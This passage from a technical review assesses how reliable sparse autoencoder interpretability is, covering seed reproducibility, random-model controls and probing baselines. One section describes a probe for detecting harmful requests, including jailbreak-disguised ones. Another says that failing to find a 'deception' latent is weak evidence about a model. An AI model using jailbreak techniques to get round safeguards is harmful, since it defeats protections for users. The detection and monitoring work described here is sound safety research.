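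Board games offer a more complete list of features. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The board position after each move is known exactly, so the researchers could define features such as "there is a knight on F3". One score, coverage, measures how many of these features the latents capture, and another measures how well the latents can reconstruct the whole board.

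*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the same work, reports that SAEs on the trained models did much better than SAEs on a random model. Individual neurons in the Othello model also did quite well, so some of the board could be read without an SAE.

The rules of the game determine what is on the board, but not how the model represents it. An Othello model might record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move instead of whether it is black or white. A test based on colour would then give a low score to an SAE that had found the model's actual features.

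### What a toy result can prove

The four-feature toy model, though only one example, proves that SAEs can absorb features even when the features are linear, sparse and orthogonal. A latent that looks clean may therefore not fire every time it should. Showing that absorption occurs in a language model, and how often, required experiments on Gemma.

A success in a toy experiment proves less than a failure. Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered every feature when the features were independent, but not when one feature implied another. To know which result applies to a language model, you would have to know which of its features imply others, and that is part of what people use SAEs to find out.

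In a toy experiment, the experimenter chooses what the features are, how often they occur, whether they depend on one another and whether they combine linearly. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for instance, every synthetic feature occurs independently, and the activation is an exact weighted sum of the active ones. This is a sensible way to test a theory that makes these assumptions. But if someone labelled one of the synthetic directions "deception" and an SAE recovered it, the result would show only that SAEs can find a direction of that kind when it exists, and would be no evidence that a production model has one.

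Synthetic data is also useful for checking the measures people apply to SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to compare 35 trained SAEs with three deliberately damaged ones and an ideal one built from the true features. A measure that doesn't distinguish the ideal SAE from the damaged ones is not worth using on a language model, where no ideal SAE is available.

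Toy experiments can provide indirect evidence about real models if different assumptions lead to different predictions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that their benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models, such as probes outperforming SAEs. This is encouraging but weak evidence that language models resemble the benchmark, because data with other kinds of features might produce the same patterns. They suggest building synthetic models under rival assumptions, for example with features on curved surfaces instead of straight lines, and comparing how SAEs train on each model and on real activations. If only one assumption produced the behaviour seen in a language model, that would be a good reason to prefer that assumption.

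## Retraining the dictionary with other data, sizes and seeds

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers test an SAE indirectly by training a second one on activations from the same model and checking whether the same latents appear. If a latent disappears when only the SAE's random starting weights change, it is hard to argue that it is one of the model's true features. A latent's reappearance is weaker evidence that it is one, because flaws that the training loss rewards, such as absorption, should also recur in every run.

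### Deciding whether a latent came back

Latent numbering differs between training runs, so Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match latents across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They run it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. In their first pair of SAEs, this threshold roughly separates a cluster of high similarities from a cluster of low ones.

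A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, but it still allows an angle of about 46 degrees between the two directions. At the threshold, a latent's partner has the direction

$$d' = 0.7\,d + 0.71\,u$$

where $d$ is the latent's own direction and $u$ is some unit vector perpendicular to it. The slope of a target along $d'$ is 0.7 times its slope along $d$ plus 0.71 times its slope along $u$, which could be anything. Two latents that count as the same can therefore have quite different attributions.

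Other papers use looser rules. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compare only decoder directions and let several latents match the same one. One-to-one pairing gave them almost the same set of matched latents. Ignoring the encoder is riskier, because two latents with the same decoder direction can in principle fire at different times, though in practice they mostly don't. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared two GPT-2 SAEs and found that, among pairs of latents with a decoder similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents fired.

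### More training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the amount of data. They trained a reference SAE on activations from 500 million tokens, trained others on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million, and matched the latents using Paulo and Belrose's rule. The table shows how many latents per thousand matched one in the reference SAE. BatchTopK is a version of TopK in which $K$ is an average over a batch, so some tokens get more active latents than others.

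| | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 22 | 169 | 289 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 284 | 411 | 473 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 11 | 88 | 182 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 186 | 252 | 295 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 17 | 84 | 149 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 235 | 291 | 322 |

In the BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma trained on 50 million tokens, 71.1% of latents had no close match in the reference, but the dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as the reference did. On the preserved-performance score, where 1 matches the original model, the BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma were on average only 0.007 below the reference when trained on 5 million tokens and 0.002 below it when trained on 50 million.

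That score makes differences look small, as it did for the Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer. The gaps in prediction loss are roughly 0.07 at 5 million tokens, which is noticeable, and 0.02 at 50 million.

Ghosh and colleagues also report a weaker kind of match, which requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree on a partner but sets no minimum similarity. Two thirds of the latents in the 5-million-token BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma matched in this way, but such a match is weak evidence that a latent has reappeared. In one matched pair from the ReLU SAEs, the small dictionary's latent fired on medical words, particularly ones about cancer, and its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code.

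Some of the agreement may also come from the starting weights. Two of the three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which is very unlikely by chance with thousands of latents. The ReLU runs probably started from the same random weights, so latents that moved only a little during training would tend to match the latents with the same index in the other dictionary. SAEs trained from independent seeds might share fewer latents than the SAEs in the table.

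It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the data. The paper states that each activation was used once, in batches of 2,048, which gives about 2,400 updates for 5 million tokens and 244,000 for 500 million. But it also states that the number of optimization steps was the same at every budget, which contradicts the first statement. If the first is right, the SAEs trained on less data also had fewer updates.

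More data did not always help, since on Gemma the ReLU SAEs trained on 500 million tokens had more absorption than those trained on 5 million. When Ghosh and colleagues selected training activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling at random, reconstruction got worse, but language models could describe the latents better in 79% of the comparisons. An SAE's latents may therefore be easy to describe partly because its training data was unusual.

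The reference in this study is another SAE, so a latent without a match in it could be a good one that the reference missed. The most matches we could expect per thousand is not 1,000 but the number that two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds would share, which the main comparison doesn't include. Ghosh and colleagues prove that as the data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converges on the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that every best solution has the same latents and that training finds such a solution. Experiments with different seeds give good reason to doubt that both assumptions hold.

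### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, but they shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched. So the latents seem to divide into two groups, one found in nearly every run and the other in almost none.

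A clear description doesn't guarantee that a latent is in the first group. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict its firing with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in another run fired on characters inside longer words, and the two had an average similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to illustrate the contrast, but they also found that a substantial number of latents that appeared in only one SAE had high scores, although latents that appeared in many SAEs scored higher on average.

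Earlier work found less dependence on the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to the seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite previous findings that GPT-2 SAEs shared over 90% of their latents, though those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Overlap also increased with longer training and was lower for SAEs that were wider or had more active latents.

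Shared starting weights can make SAEs look more reproducible than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope used the same seed. If an attribution reappears at a neighbouring layer or another L0 in that suite, the shared seed may be part of the reason. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 avoid this problem. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Aligned Training* that a shared initialization also explains the stability others had reported for archetypal SAEs, which tie their latents to examples from the data.

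### Noise or an arbitrary basis

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For each latent in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a close match. The average latent had a match in about 75% of them. Roughly half the latents were stable, meaning that they had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 8% to 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

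The 75% is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies used different models, widths, positions in the network and matching rules, and a percentage of shared latents is hard to interpret without those details.

Several results suggest that unstable latents are mostly noise. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction harmed its accuracy and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely they fire. Unstable latents also tended to concern spelling. Their descriptions contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, as in "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", compared with 11% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents mentioned a "phrase" 32% of the time, compared with 4% for unstable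 ones. GPT-5 could tell whether a description belonged to a stable or unstable latent with 88% accuracy.

A latent for words starting with "Tor" could have the highest attribution when the model has to complete "Toron" with "to", even though the latent is inactive on most sentences.

With more training data, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, which suggests that too little training doesn't explain all of them. Their decoder directions also had structure that was similar across SAEs. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on SAEs with other seeds, and the subspace that best captured the unstable latents of one SAE captured those of another almost equally well.

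Gerasimov and colleagues therefore suggest that different runs find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. For example, any two perpendicular axes can describe every point in a plane, and there is no geometric reason to prefer one pair over another. On this reading, the unstable latents describe something real, but their individual directions are arbitrary.

They showed that this can happen in synthetic data with 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Of these features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs agreed on the plane far better than chance.

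However, the experimenters had put 20 features with definite directions in the plane, and the SAEs failed to find them. The researchers recovered some of the 20 by clustering what was left of the activations after subtracting the other features. So when SAEs disagree about how to divide a region, the model may still have definite features there.

The subspace result is also less precise for GPT-2 than for the toy case. The unstable latents had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses) of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable ones. Knowing that a latent lies in a 450-dimensional subspace doesn't narrow down its direction much. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that an arbitrary basis accounts for every unstable latent, and some may well be noise.

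### Making the dictionary more stable

The type of SAE makes a large difference to stability. These figures from Gerasimov and colleagues are for layer 7 of GPT-2:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

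ReLU SAEs are the most stable, but their latents aren't necessarily the most accurate. Their sparsity penalty may push every run towards the same solution, so a combined latent such as "red circle" in the toy experiments could appear in every run even if it is wrong.

One way to improve TopK SAEs is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE built from them. The new SAE had few unstable latents and explained almost as much variance as the original. On SAEBench, it did slightly better at probing and slightly worse on the two tests that ablate latents. Some latents became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

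Brzozowski and Chung instead constrain each latent so that the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions is exactly 1. Adding one unit of the latent's decoder direction to the activation then raises the latent's input by one unit, which seems a reasonable requirement. On Gemma 2 2B, the constraint made SAEs trained with different seeds more similar and reduced the number of dead latents.

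In an ordinary SAE, the same dot product can serve as a rough check on a latent without retraining. It correlated at 0.65 with how closely the latent matched one in another SAE. That is good enough to flag suspicious latents in a public suite, but it can't replace training a second SAE.

### Wider dictionaries

Researchers once hoped that a sufficiently wide SAE would find all of a model's features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 with up to 16 million latents, the largest on 40 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts the reconstruction error from the number of latents $n$ and the number active per token. With 32 active latents, it simplifies to

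$$E(n) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

where $E$ is the fraction of variance unexplained. Doubling the width reduces the first term by about 11%, so halving it takes a dictionary about 70 times as wide. The second term doesn't depend on the width at all. If the formula held indefinitely, even an enormous dictionary would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained.

Gao and colleagues point out that the formula can't hold indefinitely. An infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every possible activation without error by giving each one its own latent, with only one latent active at a time. It would explain nothing, because its latents would just be a list of activations.

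Even with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. The SAE's preserved-performance score was still 98.2%.

Wider SAEs also need more data. The number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an SAE four times as wide needs about two and a half times as many tokens. This complicates the finding that wider SAEs share fewer latents across seeds, because wider SAEs trained on the same number of tokens are further from finishing training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effect of width varied with the model. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

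#### New latents, split latents and combined latents

Leask and colleagues studied what the additional latents in a wider SAE do. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An inserted latent that improves the reconstruction adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, while one that makes it worse duplicates information that the smaller SAE already represented.

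Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fired on "make sure". Both SAEs had a higher reconstruction error on text where this latent fired, but the increase was twice as large for the smallest. This is fairly direct evidence that a narrow dictionary can miss a feature entirely, as the London boroughs test also suggested for Claude 3 Sonnet.

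Other latents in the wider SAEs were refined versions of latents in the narrower ones. Feature splitting is the best-known case. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split in a larger dictionary into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. A few latents in the wider SAEs resembled several latents from the narrower ones, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square".

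Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to see whether such latents have parts. This "meta-SAE" split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about as wide as the meta-SAE.

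The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so those parts may leave out much of the Einstein latent. A direction can also be a sum of others without the model using them separately. To show that the model does use them separately, someone would have to remove only the Germany part and check that answers about Einstein's nationality change while answers about his physics don't.

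Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible, but using the same data to choose the width and to evaluate the result will make the result look better than it should.

### Attributions that depend on the dictionary

An attribution can be faithful to a latent even if another training run would not have produced that latent. Suppose part of an activation lies in a plane and equals $(2, 2)$. The target rises by 1 for each unit along the first axis and doesn't change along the second. One SAE has latents along the two axes, and another has latents rotated by about 37 degrees. The baseline is zero.

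| | Direction | Activation | Slope of target | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE 1, latent 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| SAE 1, latent 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SAE 2, latent 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.24 |
| SAE 2, latent 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.24 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly. Because the target is linear here, ablating any of the four latents changes the target by exactly the amount in the last column. But someone using the first SAE would report a single cause, while someone using the second would report a strong cause and a weak opposing one. Ablation can't show which of them is right, because both correctly predicted the results of their own ablations.

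The attributions add up to 2 in both cases because the latents together span the same plane. The researchers could then agree that this plane contributes 2 to the target, and either could check it by removing the plane from the activation and running the model. So a claim about a subspace can still hold after retraining even when the attributions of its individual latents change. Such a claim is more informative when the subspace is small, since removing 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would change almost any output.

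Claims about reconstruction also hold up fairly well, since SAEs with quite different latents reconstruct activations almost equally well. So do claims that a few latents contain enough information for some classification task. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the accuracy of a classifier using the single best latent differed by less than 0.04 on average between the smaller SAEs for Gemma and the reference. The classifier could use whichever latent worked best in each SAE, so the same latent didn't have to reappear.

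The claim that a latent is one of the model's own units needs much more support. At a minimum, the latent should reappear in SAEs trained from independent random weights, and its attribution to the same target should be similar in each. A researcher should report the matching rule, the threshold and the number of seeds with the result. Even then, the latent could be a reproducible combination of features, so other widths are worth checking too.

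Showing that a model lacks a feature is even harder, because one SAE may have missed it by chance. If each run had a 25% chance of finding the feature, as with the features confined to a plane in the synthetic data, five independent runs would all miss it about 24% of the time. If the chance were 5%, they would all miss it 77% of the time. If the feature is too rare for dictionaries of that width, more seeds won't help. Searching an SAE for a deception latent and finding none shows that this dictionary doesn't have an obvious one, which is weak evidence about the model.

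## Comparisons with random dictionaries, random networks and simpler methods

A latent can reappear in every training run and still reflect the training method or the text instead of anything the model learned. An SAE also has thousands of latents, so some will look meaningful by chance. To check for this, researchers run controls, repeating a test with an SAE whose directions are random or a language model whose weights are random. If the control scores as well as the original, the score isn't evidence that the SAE found the model's features. Comparisons with simpler methods test whether an SAE is the best tool for a given task.

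### Freezing part of the SAE

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* introduces three controls. Each is an SAE with one part held at, or close to, its random starting values while the rest trains as usual:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions never change, so training can only adjust when each latent fires and how strongly.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions never change. Training adjusts the firing thresholds and the decoder.
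- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The team trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. The table gives results for JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
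| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing accuracy, five latents | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it fires, were also close. A fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and its soft-frozen version 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

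The team concludes that these scores can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and stresses that this is a criticism of the tests and not of SAEs in general. This seems right, but the claim that the controls "match" trained SAEs depends mostly on the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. At the limit of the constraint, its decoder directions have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

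where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it. Training can choose $u$ freely, so a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. By chance, the best match among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would be only about 0.1. The team calculates that the chance of a given feature lying inside any latent's permitted region is below 1 in $10^{315}$, and infers that these latents are very unlikely to align with features beyond chance. But the calculation only rules out latents that point straight at the feature.

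#### What the editing score measures

The editing test starts with a fact such as "Paris is in France". The researchers use a trained mask to select some of the latents on "Paris", then replace their values with those on "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country of Paris but still outputs French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

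An edit that did nothing would get 0 for the first part and 1 for the second, so it would score 0.5. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that, the one with a frozen encoder 0.12 above, and the one with a frozen decoder 0.05 above. Fully random directions therefore did much worse than learned ones. The team also tested layer 19 of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, but every SAE there, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so those results provide little information about any of them.

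Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and the frozen-decoder control does train its encoder. These scores therefore can't detect a bad decoder. One of the damaged SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* has a shuffled decoder, which gives each latent another latent's direction. Any test that uses only activations must give this SAE the same score as the original.

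Across three sites and two SAE types, with three seeds each, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for editing. Three seeds are too few to show that the trained SAEs and controls perform equally in the remaining comparisons.

#### Good reconstruction with nearly random directions

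The soft-frozen control came from observing that, in ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 0.80 of the variance after 5% of the tokens, compared with 0.86 at the end. At the 5% point, most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that, when training uses little compute, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds is within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries.

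This is a serious concern for toy SAEs, because 5% of this training run was only 25 million tokens. Someone who trained an SAE for that long and looked only at reconstruction might think training was nearly finished. The Gemma Scope SAEs trained on at least eight times as many tokens as the full run, so their directions may have moved further from their starting values.

The team also tested SAEs on known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each SAE had 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other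 types 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

TopK's success shows that the equally common features were recoverable, so the other SAEs' poor results weren't due to an impossible task. But TopK had no such advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions were also competitive.

Other researchers have begun to use these controls. For example, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to numerical representations of map pixels and compares 90 ordinary training runs with 18 that use a frozen decoder.

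### SAEs on random transformers

Another control keeps the SAE training normal but removes what the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions:

- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
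- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embedding and unembedding matrices
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word gets a different vector every time

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE to score their interpretability. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the version with noise for embeddings were close to chance. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise version.

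The contrast with the noise version suggests why random models do well. A random transformer still gives the word "river" a similar vector wherever it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for "river" that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also point out that a random matrix preserves sparse structure. If the embeddings are sparse sums of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

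$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which has the same sparse amounts $z$ and only the directions are different. In their toy experiments, random MLPs even seemed to make data sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ in its strongest examples and computed the entropy

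$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is zero if the latent fires only on "river" and, with base-2 logarithms, 3 if its activation is spread evenly over eight tokens. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise similarly. Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, though, since the noise version had high entropy throughout.

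Splice loss doesn't help here, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE. Model size also matters. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models had relatively low interpretability scores, and Bricken and colleagues found that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Someone who ran this control only on a toy model might therefore wrongly trust the scores for a larger one.

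Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can fail to distinguish SAEs trained on trained models from SAEs trained on random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more in the trained models. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but notes that the three sampled latents from a random model all responded to single tokens, and that the scoring method may explain part of the similarity. The objection to the score is fair, but people use the same kind of score to argue that their SAEs work.

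Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that averaging interpretability scores over latents is also misleading in itself. Suppose 95,000 latents each fire on one particular pair of words, and 5,000 uninterpretable latents do nearly all the reconstruction. The average score would be excellent, but most of the activity on a typical prompt would be uninterpretable. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires.

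### Probing against simple baselines

If SAE latents correspond to concepts, a classifier trained on a few of them might need less data, or generalize better to new kinds of text, than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline was on the front page. They took activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token, encoded them with Gemma Scope SAEs, and trained classifiers on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

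Trying many SAEs and reporting the best would favour SAEs unfairly. To avoid this, the researchers selected the method that did best on validation data for each task, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

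SAE probes also gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples or with classes of very unequal size. They had no advantage over logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, for example in its language, the SAE probes often did worse. In preliminary tests, narrow SAEs worked about as well for probing as wide ones.

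In their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they were repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

#### DeepMind's test with harmful requests

In a 2025 post on negative results for SAEs, Smith and colleagues studied one task in more depth. They tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They tested generalisation on new datasets, new jailbreaks, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capitals.

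A linear probe on the residual stream was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 even on the new data. Probes on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they generalised worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the reconstruction lost some information. The loss looked negligible on test data that resembled the training data, where a linear probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction did only 0.002 worse than one on the original activation. On the new data, the probe on the reconstruction did 0.048 worse.

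The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the dataset. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests fired on question marks, which led the team to notice that all the questions were in the harmless set. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited too.

The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being and suggested that the field had overinvested in it. They based this on several disappointing results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, and on known problems such as absorption. They also said SAEs would remain one of their tools, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

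### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

*Position* offers a way to reconcile these failures with the successes. In probing and steering, the researcher already knows the concept and needs to detect it or make the model express it. There are many good ways to do either without an SAE. A probe can learn directly from labelled examples, and a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from. A researcher can also make a model talk about something by asking it to. In one evaluation that *Position* cites, prompting and fine-tuning each beat steering with SAEs.

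An SAE may be more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, such as when studying what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Researchers would only have thought to train a probe for rhyming words if they already suspected that the model planned its rhymes.

Target-specific attribution is closer to this second kind of task, because the researcher knows the output to explain but not which latents contributed to it. A nearly perfect probe for harmful requests shows that the model's activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it to refuse. A sparse autoencoder's failure at probing is therefore weak evidence against using it for attribution, though information missing from its reconstruction is a problem for both.

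Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also disputes that DeepMind's probing test measured the quality of the SAEs. Marks argues that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce probes that generalise better, because a probe that uses only a few concepts may still use the wrong ones. A better test, in Marks's view, would let a person remove latents that seem irrelevant, as SHIFT does. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful requests is a useful task, so the gap still counts against SAEs, whatever caused it.

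SAEs need to be compared with simpler methods even when they are used for discovery rather than detection. Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could also spot flaws in a dataset by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words worked well on the biographies used to test SHIFT, so the task was easier than it had seemed. SHIFT's success is therefore weaker evidence that fixing the classifier required an SAE.

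### Controls for an attribution study

Readable top examples alone do not distinguish an SAE from these controls, because SAEs on random transformers and SAEs with soft-frozen decoders also produce them. High explained variance and good probing accuracy are not enough either, although trained SAEs usually do somewhat better. Causal editing distinguished trained SAEs from fully frozen ones at the one site where the test was informative, but not from soft-frozen ones.

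Whether intervention effects on held-out prompts can distinguish a trained SAE from a random baseline depends on what the researcher measures. Agreement between attribution and ablation is not enough, because the first-order estimate is valid for small edits along any direction, including a random one. A frozen-decoder SAE could therefore have attributions about as faithful as those of a trained SAE. Guo and colleagues found that attribution accurately predicted the effects of single ablations, which shows that the gradient estimate works but not that the SAE's directions are special.

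The size of the effects is more informative. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the slope of the target along a random unit direction is typically the gradient's length divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which is 48 for Gemma 2 2B. A latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the gradient would have about 14 times the effect of a typical random direction with the same activation. Selection reduces this advantage, because the largest effect among 160 random directions would be nearly three times the typical one. The random directions therefore have to be selected in the same way as the latents they are compared with.

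Which control to use depends on the claim:

- To claim that a latent matters more than others in the dictionary, the usual comparison with matched random latents is enough.
- To claim that its direction matters, keep the size of the edit and replace the direction with a random one. Directions drawn to have the same covariance as real activations are a fairer comparison, because they are less likely to push the model into states it never normally reaches.
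- To claim that training the SAE found useful units, train a frozen-decoder SAE on the same data and repeat the whole analysis with it, including the choice of latents.

The frozen-decoder control needs the most compute but is still feasible for a model of this size, since each SAE in *Sanity Checks* took about 12 hours on one GPU. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a similar design for an image model, with five trained SAEs, five with random decoders, and random sets of latents.

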